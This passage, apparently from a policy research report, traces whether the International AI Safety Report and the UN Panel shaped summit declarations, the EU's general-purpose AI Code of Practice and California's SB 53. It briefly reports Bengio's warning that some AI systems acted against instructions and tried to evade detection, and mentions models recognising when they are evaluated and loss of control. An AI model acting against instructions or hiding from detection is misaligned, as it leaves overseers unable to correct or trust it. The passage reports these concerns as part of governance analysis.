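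Officials may have kept working on thresholds outside the summits, but they do not seem to have reached an international agreement. In September 2026, Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, argued in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against "agreed thresholds". The two had led the safety discussions at the UN dialogue in July, so they would presumably have known if governments already had such thresholds.

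Thresholds were the ministers' most concrete promise on severe risks, but they disappeared from the summit texts within two weeks of the publication of the Report's much fuller January 2025 edition. If the Report had been driving the policy, that edition should have strengthened the work on thresholds.

### Paris: the Report in a side room

The first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit, as the Seoul ministers had hoped. The statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) does not mention it. The signatories did reaffirm their commitment "to initiate" the UN Panel, a promise from the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly had adopted in 2024. The Assembly created the panel six months after the summit.

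The statement's omission of the Report looks like a choice, or at least a sign that no delegation cared enough to insist on including it. The statement does list the work of the OECD, UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the African Union, the G7 and the G20, among others. The drafters had probably done most of their work before they could read the published Report, since Transformer obtained a draft dated 30 January, one day after publication, and the final version follows it almost word for word. But they only needed to know that the Report existed to name it, and the Seoul ministers had named the interim version within days.

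Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had recently called catastrophic risks "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them, according to Transformer. Citing the Report alongside that view would have been awkward, since governments had commissioned it to examine the evidence on such risks. The signatories explicitly described only a threat to "information integrity" as a risk, though they also discussed jobs, energy use and market concentration.

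Officials in Paris were working on the Report's future even though their leaders left it out of the summit statement. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources took part in a "Trust in AI" track on improving what Bletchley and Seoul had set up, including the Report, the network of AI safety institutes and the companies' safety commitments. This is some evidence that governments valued having an assessment, but it does not show that they used one.

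Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the Paris statement. China and India signed, but the United States and the UK refused. The statement did not mention the Report, which the UK had commissioned.

### New Delhi: no risks at all

India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw had written a foreword for the 2026 edition of the Report, so India seemed more supportive of it. But the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, issued sixteen days after that edition came out, mentioned neither the Report nor the UN Panel.

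The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The Seoul ministers had used "risk" or "risks" more than twenty times, in a text about twice as long, and the Paris signatories once. The closest the New Delhi signatories came was to agree that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They did not refer to the assessment meant to deepen that understanding, although a new edition had just appeared with a foreword by an Indian minister.

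What delegates heard about the Report at the summit could not have changed the declaration much, because a draft from before the summit is nearly identical to the final text. Staff at the Council of the European Union sent that draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), to national delegations on 10 February. Ninety countries endorsed the final declaration, including the United States, China, Russia and the UK, as did the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

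AI companies made a separate set of voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that the companies agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages and cultural settings. The statistics could give later editions of the Report better evidence on jobs. But neither promise deals with misuse or loss of control, which had worried governments at Bletchley.

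Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed loss of control and other risks "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this appeared in the official outcome. If he is right, the declaration is a poor guide to what delegates were thinking, and the Report may have influenced some of those conversations. But Brakel did not attribute the urgency to the Report, and it could also have come from delegates using the latest models.

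### Why did the Report drop out?

One explanation for why the Report lost its place is that governments had deliberately turned from AI's risks, which are the Report's subject, to AI's opportunities. Kraus finds the same change in forums where the Report had no formal role. The G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI, for example, does not contain the word "safety". Kraus attributes the change mainly to the Trump administration, but also to competition with China, industry lobbying, and growing evidence that AI is useful and profitable. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance complained of "hand-wringing about safety".

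The change of government in Washington cannot explain everything, because France had begun planning its summit well before the 2024 US election. It had also already changed its position on regulation. According to Kraus, France first proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy about 18 months later in opposing such rules. In between, investors put €105 million into Mistral, a French AI company co-founded by a former French minister. Kraus thinks France's reversal was connected to Mistral. On this view, the hosts wrote their own priorities into the texts.

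That fits New Delhi even better than Paris. India organised its declaration around seven themes of its own, and most sections refer to something the summit produced, such as a charter, a "commons" or a playbook. The declaration names no outside body or agreement on AI, so the Report's absence is weaker evidence of indifference than it is in Paris, where the drafters named nearly everyone else.

The omissions may also have been needed to get more signatures. The Seoul ministers' statement had 28 parties, the Paris statement 60 and the New Delhi declaration 92, and more parties meant more possible objections to the wording. Nolan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI in a speech at New Delhi. A reference to a UN panel could have led the US to withhold its endorsement.

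This explanation works less well for the Report itself. The United States and the UK did not sign in Paris even though the text left the Report out, and merely noting its publication would not have committed anyone to its contents. If negotiators had dropped the Report to gain signatures, an early draft would mention it and a later one would not. The known drafts from Paris and New Delhi are too close to the final texts to test this, but the New Delhi draft is labelled "revised", so there was at least one earlier version.

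The host's priorities probably explain most of what happened in New Delhi. In Paris, the host's priorities and a wider loss of interest in safety favored the same outcome. Any of these explanations could be true even if governments had not read the Report's findings and rejected them. They may just not have needed the Report for the texts they wanted to write.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The General Assembly had guaranteed the UN Panel a place on the programme of the Global Dialogue, an advantage the Report never had at a summit. The timetable in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* gave the Panel an hour on 6 July 2026, straight after the opening ceremony. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the two-day meeting.

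The Panel's preliminary report came out only five days earlier, too late to shape the agenda. The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had already sorted the General Assembly's prescribed topics into four themes. They had also gathered more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, which means helping countries develop the skills, institutions and infrastructure that AI requires. Most other groups put safety first.

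The Panel's leaders therefore had somewhat different priorities from their audience. In an interview on the eve of the meeting, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). He also wanted more governments to understand how AI might develop, which would be a conceptual use of the Panel's work.

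Governments' public statements suggest that the Panel had made little impression by the second day. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a machine-made transcript, covers the plenary on the afternoon of 7 July. Of the first 18 speakers, who represented 17 countries and the EU, only the EU and Ireland mentioned the Panel, and neither described any of its findings. Roberto Viola of the European Commission said that the Panel's preliminary findings had "already made a contribution to this dialogue", and Ireland's minister welcomed the report and promised continued support.

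Other speakers cited different sources. Germany's minister named the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. The minister from Côte d'Ivoire quoted a study's estimate that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the economy by 2030. Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, could have mentioned the Panel when she said that much about AI's risks was still unknown, but she instead cited a list of safety research priorities that experts had drawn up at a meeting in Singapore. Several speakers backed the UN Secretary-General's proposal for a global AI fund. The US representative spoke mostly about adoption and voluntary cooperation with industry.

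One afternoon of speeches may not be typical, because delegates who spoke the day before, just after the Panel's presentation, had more reason to refer to it. Ministers also tend to bring prepared speeches, and five days is a short time to revise one. But mentioning the report took Ireland only a sentence, and most of these governments did not mention it.

People with a role in running the UN process made more use of the Panel. According to a United Nations transcript of the safety session, Finlay named the address by Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, as one of two moments that had stood out the previous day. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, went further at the press briefing in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. She cited the Panel's conclusion that there are concrete steps for closing the gap in AI governance, but that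 they require sustained investment in countries' capacities. This counts as citing a finding as evidence, the third rung of the ladder, although Baerbock called the preliminary report "final". It is also fairly clearly strategic use, because she was arguing for a UN role in AI governance that the Assembly had approved a year earlier.

### Did the co-chairs' summary draw on the Panel?

The Dialogue's two co-chairs published a summary in September, but there was no joint declaration. The *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, from the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET), lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging. Countries largely agreed that AI holds great promise if they weigh its opportunities against its risks, that closing deep divides in computing power and skills requires investment, that human rights and especially children need protection, and that nobody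 can govern AI alone. The four areas do not include deception by AI systems or loss of control over them.

One phrase from the co-chairs, on the need to build "capacity, not access alone", does resemble the Panel's work. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of its report, the Panel had argued that the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, and not just from unequal access to it. The Panel had presented this argument at the co-chairs' meeting, so the co-chairs had the chance to borrow it.

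But governments had ranked capacity-building first in the consultations, before the Panel published anything. In the United Nations transcript, the minister from the Maldives calls the AI divide "a divide in people and skills, not only in access to tools", without mentioning the Panel. The minister might have taken the contrast between capacity and access from the presentation the day before, but it is also common in development policy. The co-chairs would probably have written something similar if the Panel had never existed. The Panel may have taken up the theme because governments cared about it.

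Some people who follow these meetings closely give the assessments more credit. Tanner and colleagues summarise, without attributing remarks, a private discussion held on 23 July about the summer's events. Participants saw growing agreement about AI's risks across international forums, and thought that the Report and the Panel's report were part of the reason. They also thought that the Panel had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. This is useful testimony about conceptual use, but AI policy specialists are much more likely than the average delegate to have read both reports. The agreement they noticed was also missing from the four areas that the co-chairs listed.

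### After Geneva

The Panel's best opportunity to influence a UN text is still ahead. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, said at the United Nations press briefing that the co-chairs' summary and the Panel's report would together be the foundation for talks in 2027. In October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed new co-chairs for the second Dialogue, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. They must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

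People involved disagree about how well this arrangement connects the Panel to the negotiators. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora wrote that scientists and diplomats are working "on separate tracks, with no structured way to talk to one another", and asked for a formal channel into the negotiations. This slightly exaggerates the separation, because the Panel's co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and did so on 19 June, according to a United Nations transcript. But those briefings only get the evidence to governments. Negotiators drafting a common understanding don't have to explain how it relates to the Panel's findings, or ask the Panel about it.

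At a high-level meeting on 23 September, Bengio also warned the Security Council's members that some companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports. He then called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. These proposals went beyond the report by the Panel, whose co-chairs believe that including recommendations would politicise its evidence.

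If governments do set up an incident-reporting system, it will be hard to tell how much the Panel contributed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also asked the same meeting for fast and accurate incident reporting, and Finlay and Bogantes Zamora had called for clear incident reporting two days earlier. By early December 2026, no international agreement or decision could be clearly traced to the preliminary report.

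A planned brief on child safety may have better prospects. Governments in Geneva already agreed that children need protection, and Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador and López's fellow co-chair, thought countries might set aside their political differences on this issue. The Panel would first have to persuade many governments that loss of control belongs on the list.

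## Did the assessments shape the EU's rules for general-purpose AI?

The EU's AI Act binds any company that offers a powerful AI model in Europe, whereas summit declarations are not binding. If the Report had changed the Act, or the code that spells out its requirements, that would matter more than repeated mentions in declarations. The evidence is also better than for the summits, because the code's drafters published three drafts before the final text and often explained their changes.

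### What the rules require

The Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks that are specific to the most capable models. A model falls into this group by default if training it took more than 10^25 basic calculations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks.

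These duties leave a lot open, such as which risks a company has to look for. The Code of Practice fills in these details for companies that choose to sign it. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted it over about nine months. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face its strictest part, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

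The Safety and Security Chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments. A company first writes a framework for managing risk. For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks, estimates how likely and severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable by criteria it set in advance. If they aren't, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back, and assess the risks again. It also sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

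Companies have some freedom over which risks they identify, but they must always assess four. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. If a scientific assessment of AI's risks influenced any part of the Code, it was most plausibly this list.

### What the Report came too late to influence

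| Date | EU rules | Assessments and other international texts |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Negotiations on the Act | G7 code of conduct; Bletchley declaration |
| December 2023 | Political agreement on the Act | |
| March 2024 | European Parliament approves the Act | |
| May 2024 | | Report, interim version |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft of the Code | |
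| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | |
| 29 January 2025 | | Report, first full edition |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code | |
| 3 February 2026 | | Report, second full edition |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce the duties | UN Panel's preliminary report came out in July |

The Report cannot have shaped the Act, including its definition of systemic risk, its training threshold and its duties for providers. The UK had only just commissioned the Report when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved the wording two months before the Report's interim version came out.

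Recital 110 is the Act's fullest account of the risks. A recital is an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles of an EU law. It imposes no duties, but it guides how people interpret the articles. Legislators attributed much of the recital's list to "international approaches", and the wording shows that they meant the Bletchley declaration and the G7 code of conduct. The phrase about intentional misuse and unintended issues of control comes from the declaration. The recital then covers weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication, bias, disinformation and chain reactions, in the same order and nearly the same words as the G7 code.

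The Code's drafters worked from this recital. Samwald and colleagues wrote that they had arrived at the four risks partly by taking into account international approaches under recital 110 and Article 56, which provides for codes of practice. The Code's wording supports this. Legislators had described the cyber risk in the recital in terms of "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use". In their second draft, the drafters gave automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation and attack scaling as examples. In the final text, five months after the full Report came out, they added "operational use", which brought the wording closer to the recital.

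The weapons category is similar. The 2025 edition of the Report has a section on biological and chemical attacks. The Code, like the recital, also covers radiological and nuclear attacks.

The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the recital, so it is more likely to have come from the Report. But it was common in policy documents before the Report existed. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), written for the Bletchley summit, names "misuse, loss of control and societal harms" as the risks that the summit would discuss. These are quite close to the Report's categories of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The categories in the Report and the Code probably both come from the same discussions in 2023.

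### How the list changed from draft to draft

The table shows which risks each version told every provider to assess, and where the same risks appear in the Report's 2025 edition.

| Risk | Category in the Report | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Malicious use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Malicious use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
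| Manipulation | Malicious use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Yes | Yes, as "loss of human oversight" | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale discrimination | Malfunctions | Yes | Yes, if illegal | No | No |

The first draft also listed the use of AI to automate AI research as a separate risk, and the drafters later merged it into the risk of loss of human oversight.

None of the versions groups the risks as the Report does. The Report's third category, systemic risks, is missing from the table. In the 2025 edition, this category covered jobs, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright, among other things, and the drafters never put any of these on the list that every provider must assess. Both texts use the term "systemic risk" often, but with different meanings. An AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon is a systemic risk under the Act, but the Report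 classifies it as malicious use.

Some critics thought from the start that the list was too speculative. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the first draft, warned that putting so much effort into these categories could take resources away from risks "more grounded in recent evidence". The interim Report could have helped the drafters answer this criticism for cyber offence, but much less for loss of control, because it reported that experts disagreed about how plausible that was. The drafters still kept loss of control on the list.

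The biggest change came in the third draft, when the drafters took discrimination off the list. Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that this draft came out on 11 March 2025. By then, the drafters had had almost six weeks with the full edition of the Report, which has a section on bias. If they had been following the Report, its publication should have made them more likely to keep discrimination on the list.

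A likelier explanation is the Act's definition, which covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. Much weaker models can also discriminate, for example when an employer uses one to screen job applicants. The drafters were also trying to shorten the text, and the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says they focused mainly on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying it.

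The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected within a week. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that recital 110 names discrimination and harm to privacy, and that the drafters left both off the new list. In a joint letter that CDT (2025) published the same month, civil society groups added that the draft diverged from an international consensus, and cited the Report as an example of that consensus. The groups cared about fundamental rights long before the Report came out, so this was a strategic use of it.

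They got part of what they wanted. The final Code requires companies to list possible risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Companies must draw on examples that include discrimination and privacy. The third draft had put fundamental rights among the risks for "potential consideration". The letter may have contributed to this change, but the Report probably contributed little. Samwald and colleagues took the five headings directly from the Act's definition of systemic risk.

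Other late changes fit the Report somewhat better. The second draft lists six kinds of safety measure for companies to consider, such as filtering training data. The final Code keeps those six and adds two, one on making groups of AI agents safe and one on new techniques, such as those for making a model's written-out reasoning transparent. The full edition of the Report, published between the two, covered AI agents extensively. But everyone else in the field was discussing them too, because companies had begun to release agents and models that reason at length. The drafters would have had to deal with both even without the Report.

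The drafters also expanded the list of capabilities that can create systemic risk to include a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated. The final Code came out almost seven months before the 2026 edition, which reported a similar finding about models that recognise tests. The drafters had required monitoring after release even earlier, in December 2024. A researcher who compared only the latest versions of the two documents could easily get the direction of influence wrong.

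### The Report in the second draft

The clearest evidence for influence is a passage in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024). The draft lists the considerations used to choose its five risks. One of these, "Coverage", was whether major international frameworks and guidance sufficiently recognised a risk. The draft cites four examples: the G7 code of conduct, the interim Report, an interim report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, and an OECD paper on future AI risks.

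This ranks above a mention on the ladder of uptake, because the drafters cited the Report as part of the evidence for choosing which risks companies must assess. Companies would also have committed to using the same considerations when they added risks of their own, so they could have checked whether the Report covered a new risk when deciding whether to include it. If the final Code had kept the passage, the Report would have been on the fifth rung, as part of an operative rule.

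The drafters removed the reference from the final Safety and Security Chapter, which does not cite the Report anywhere, including in its ten commitments, glossary and appendices. They don't seem to have singled the Report out, because they also dropped two neighbouring considerations, whether companies can assess a risk and whether anyone has already done so. The AI Office had warned in the second draft that some of this material might fit better in its own guidelines. The interim Report was also out of date by then, so it would have been awkward to name in a code meant to last for years.

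Still, Samwald and colleagues do refer to an outside study, by the research organisation RAND, on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model). The second draft had relied on RAND's scale of security levels, which sets out what a company has to achieve and lets a regulator check whether it has done so. The Report makes no recommendations, so it has no such scale.

By the counterfactual standard, the Report probably contributed very little to the choice of the five risks. The G7 code covers all five in some form, so the coverage test would have given the same result if the drafters had never heard of the Report. Coverage in the Report was also not enough to get a risk selected, since the drafters left out copyright and the labour market, which the interim version discussed.

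It is also unclear whether the drafters used the test to choose the risks or wrote it down afterwards. They described the second draft's main change to this part as including "the considerations that we used to create this taxonomy". This suggests that they had applied the test from the beginning, since the first draft already listed all five risks, four under much the same names and the fifth under its older name. But people who have to defend a list in public naturally look for respectable documents that agree with them, and the passage would look the same if the drafters had done that.

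In the boxes explaining their other revisions, the drafters mostly credited feedback rather than scientific assessments. By the second draft, they had received 427 submissions to a consultation and 354 responses to a survey on the first draft. On external testing, for instance, companies feared a strict requirement would amount to needing approval before release, while others wanted testing to be compulsory. The drafters settled on external testing in certain cases, with an exception for companies that cannot find a qualified tester. This compromise came from the consultation, though the Report could have informed either side.

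Comparing the dates of the Report and the Code is a weaker test of influence than usual, because Bengio led both the Report and one of the Code's working groups. He could have brought unpublished findings to the drafters.

### Could later assessments enter through the Code?

Measure 2.1 of the final Code is a formal channel for new evidence. When companies list possible risks, they must take into account general information that is not about any particular model and what they know about their own model and similar ones. They must also take into account relevant information that they receive, directly or through public releases, from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, or other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose.

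The scientific panel in this measure is the EU's own and is unrelated to the UN Panel, despite the similar name. Under the Act, an alert from this panel can lead the Commission to classify a model as having systemic risk. Neither the Report nor the UN Panel has this power. Samwald and colleagues cite the international network of AI safety institutes as an example of an initiative the AI Office could endorse, but they don't mention the Report.

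An international assessment could still affect companies' obligations in several ways. If the AI Office endorsed the Report or the UN Panel, companies would have to consider what it publishes. The AI Office or the EU's panel could also pass on a particular finding. For example, if the AI Office sent companies the UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in and told them it was relevant to loss of control, every company that had signed the chapter would have to take the brief into account, even though the UN Panel has no authority over them.

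Outsiders would find it hard to tell how often this happens. An endorsement would probably be public, but the AI Office could also contact a company privately. Companies give the AI Office full versions of their risk frameworks and model reports, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company could therefore cite the Report in every full version without anyone else knowing.

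Companies can also use the Report without prompting from the AI Office. The Code directs them to gather general information about each risk and suggests literature reviews as one method. The Report is a free review of this literature, so a company's risk team would have good reason to start there. But the team could also go straight to the studies, and a company with its own safety researchers may know about them before the Report covers them.

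The Report could also influence enforcement. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose AI. Its officials may have to decide whether a company's testing is "state of the art", a phrase that appears throughout the Code, and the Report would be an obvious reference if that were disputed. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines are less likely to show the Report's influence, as they mainly explain which models and companies the rules cover.

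The chairs who drafted the chapter apparently did not expect outside assessments to keep the AI Office informed. In their Future of Life Institute statement, they complained that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to follow the frontier of AI development and work out its implications for the Office. They proposed a foresight unit to do this and did not mention the Report, even though much of its purpose is to track the frontier for governments. They may have thought that a yearly publication was too slow, or that somebody has to translate its findings into regulatory decisions. They also wanted the Code reviewed regularly, for example every two years. On that schedule, the first review would be in mid-2027, and its drafters could use the Report's 2026 edition and the UN Panel's work.

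### How likely is influence on each part?

| Part of the rules | Influence of the Report | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Act's duties, training threshold and recital 110 | Ruled out | Legislators finished before the interim Report |
| Weapons, cyber offence and manipulation as specified risks | Unlikely | Common source in the G7 code and recital 110 |
| Loss of control as a specified risk | Possible, probably small | Older phrase, but the most disputed of the four |
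| AI agents and test recognition in the final Code | Possible | New models and research would explain both |
| The drafters' justification for the second draft's five risks | Likely | They named the interim Report |
| Removal of discrimination from the list | None visible | The full Report had a section on bias |

"Likely" applies only to how the drafters justified their list of risks. They probably consulted the interim Report and found it useful that an assessment commissioned by governments had identified the same risks. This use falls somewhere between instrumental and strategic, but the final chapter doesn't cite the Report, and the Report probably didn't change which risks companies have to assess.

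This judgement is most likely to be wrong about loss of control. Almost nobody disputes that cyberattacks are a risk, so that item would have stayed in without any assessment. Loss of control had more critics, and recital 110 mentions it only indirectly. A report that treated it as a serious scientific question would have helped drafters who wanted to keep it, even if the report recorded disagreement about the answer. The published drafts don't show whether anyone argued for keeping it on that basis, but records of the working groups' discussions could.

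## Which national laws, strategies and parliaments cite the assessments?

California is the best place outside the EU to look for the Report's influence on a binding law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this made California the first US state with a law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Newsom had earlier asked a group of experts for advice. They relied heavily on the Report, and a committee of legislators then quoted both the experts and the Report. All these documents are public, so readers can trace ideas, and even single phrases, from the Report towards the law.

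### Newsom's veto and the working group

In September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and tougher bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut the model down, and submit to outside audits. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models and, according to a California Senate press release, asked it for such an analysis.

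The demand for better evidence came from Newsom, four months before the first full edition of the Report was published. The interim version was already out, but he did not mention it in the part of the veto message that legislators later quoted.

The working group published a draft in March 2025 and a final version in June. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write that they "build directly upon" the Report in describing AI's capabilities and risks. They quote its definition of artificial general intelligence, a possible future AI that matches or surpasses humans on almost all cognitive tasks. They also adopt its three categories of risk and distinction between risks with clear evidence of harm, such as scams and bias, and risks for which evidence is still growing.

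They use the Report much more heavily than the summit declarations or the EU's Code of Practice do. The most important idea they took from it is probably the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early on limited evidence might adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared when the harm arrives.

### Did the Report lead to the working group's proposals?

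Bommasani and colleagues respond to the evidence dilemma by arguing that governments should adopt policies that produce the missing evidence. They say the gaps "motivate" three proposals: making companies publish more about their models, giving outside researchers access, and collecting reports of harm after a model's release (adverse event reporting).

The Report therefore helped Bommasani and colleagues state the problem, but the solutions came mostly from other sources. They name the Report only in the first of their six sections. Their case for transparency relies on an index that scores major developers on how much they disclose. The developers averaged just 15% for disclosing how people use their models and with what effects. The historical evidence comes from tobacco and energy companies, which hid what they knew about the harm their products did, and from the early internet, whose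 designers left security problems that were hard to fix later.

For adverse event reporting, Bommasani and colleagues build on a recommendation by the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. They note in a footnote that some of them also wrote that recommendation. Because those people had already proposed such a system to the federal government, they would very likely have proposed it to California even without the Report.

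The final version also contains evidence that was too recent for the Report, whose first full edition covers research up to early December 2024. Reviewers of the March draft had pointed out that AI had advanced, so the working group added several paragraphs. Most of the new evidence on dangerous capabilities came from AI companies. Anthropic, for example, had added safeguards to one of its models because it could not rule out that the model needed them. By June 2025, the working group was using the Report for its general framework and company documents for the most worrying facts.

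### One phrase from the Report to the law

SB 53 most clearly reflects the Report in a short list of risks. *International AI Safety Report published*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, gives the original version. The table traces the list from there to the statute, using the unofficial copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| Document | Risks listed | Source credited |
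|---|---|---|
| Report, January 2025 | Large-scale labour market impacts, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, loss of control | Not applicable |
| Working group, June 2025 | The same | The Report |
| Wiener's statement on the bill, July 2025 | Hacking or biological attacks, loss of control | The working group |
| SB 53, finding (j), September 2025 | Hacking, biological attacks, loss of control | None |

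Each of these risks was already common in AI policy, so the presence of any one of them in the law would be weak evidence of the Report's influence. But legislators kept all three in the same order and wrote that the risks come from "malicious uses and malfunctions", the first two of the Report's three categories. Wiener also quoted the words in his statement and attributed them to the working group. Together, these facts are nearly conclusive evidence that the Report's wording reached the statute through the working group.

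Some of the Report's meaning changed as others cited it. Wiener left out effects on jobs, which the Report had grouped with the other emerging risks. The working group also changed the estimate of how soon harm might arrive. In Wiggin's summary of the Report, experts' estimates range from a few years to decades. Bommasani and colleagues write that some experts believe society-wide harm could come "within the next few months", and do not explain the difference. Legislators used neither estimate. Their finding says only that "there is concern" about such risks, which is vaguer than the Report but doesn't exaggerate it.

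### How legislators used the Report

In July 2025, the bill came before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The committee's written analysis quotes the evidence dilemma on its first page, before describing the bill, to answer critics who say there is too little evidence to justify regulation. This use is partly strategic, since the analysis argues for a bill whose author had wanted to regulate AI companies since at least 2024. Opponents of regulation could quote the same passage, because it also warns against acting too early.

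The committee's analysts cite the Report directly in six footnotes. Several of these are for material that the working group had not repeated, including a definition of AI agents and a projection that by 2030 some models will use 10,000 times as much computing power for training as models did in 2023.

But the committee analysts' summary of the three risk categories looks like a paraphrase of the working group's. Bommasani and colleagues shorten the Report's "malicious use risks" to "malicious risks", and the analysts repeat this odd phrase. The analysts and the working group also both use the term "foundation models", while the Report's usual term is "general-purpose AI". The footnote cites only the Report, so a citation count would attribute the passage entirely to the Report, although at least some of the wording came from the working group.

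The analysts also applied the Report's vocabulary to the past, writing that Newsom's 2024 veto message "emphasized the importance of addressing the evidence dilemma". The passage they quote from Newsom does not contain the term and predates the Report's first full edition. Newsom had made a related point, and the analysts' reading of it in the Report's terms is a small but fairly clear case of conceptual use.

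The Report was less prominent two months later, in a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The synopsis opens with the vetoed bill and then credits the working group with the policy framework. That makes sense politically, because legislators needed the signature of Newsom, who had convened the working group.

### Where the trail breaks

SB 53 begins with sixteen findings, in which the legislature gives its reasons for the law. Two of them mention the working group, but none mentions the Report. The law's definitions and its main duties for developers don't mention the Report either.

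The working group clearly influenced the law's findings, since legislators copied several of its principles almost word for word. One of those principles listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and sharing information with the public as "key instruments" for transparency, but legislators left third-party evaluations out of their version.

In July, the Assembly committee proposed requiring annual outside audits from 2030, to put the working group's advice on third-party assessment into practice. The enacted law does not require these audits. Large developers only have to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and summarise how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model.

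SB 53 kept incident reporting in much the form that the working group had recommended. The group wanted compulsory reports from developers, voluntary reports from users, and a narrow definition of what to report. Under the law, developers must report four defined kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public may also send reports. This is instrumental use of the working group's advice, the fifth rung of the ladder of uptake.

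The same clause is much harder to trace to the Report. The evidence dilemma is a reason to collect more evidence, including incident reports, but it is equally a reason to fund research or give outside researchers access to models. The working group's detailed advice on reporting also came from other fields, such as aviation and cybersecurity.

The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" is closer to the Report, since it covers weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control. But the weapons include nuclear and radiological ones, which are in the EU's rules and not in the table's list, and the definition also covers crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. It applies only to events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The July version of the bill set the casualty threshold at 100. Neither number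 came from the Report's findings, which don't define a catastrophic risk by number of deaths.

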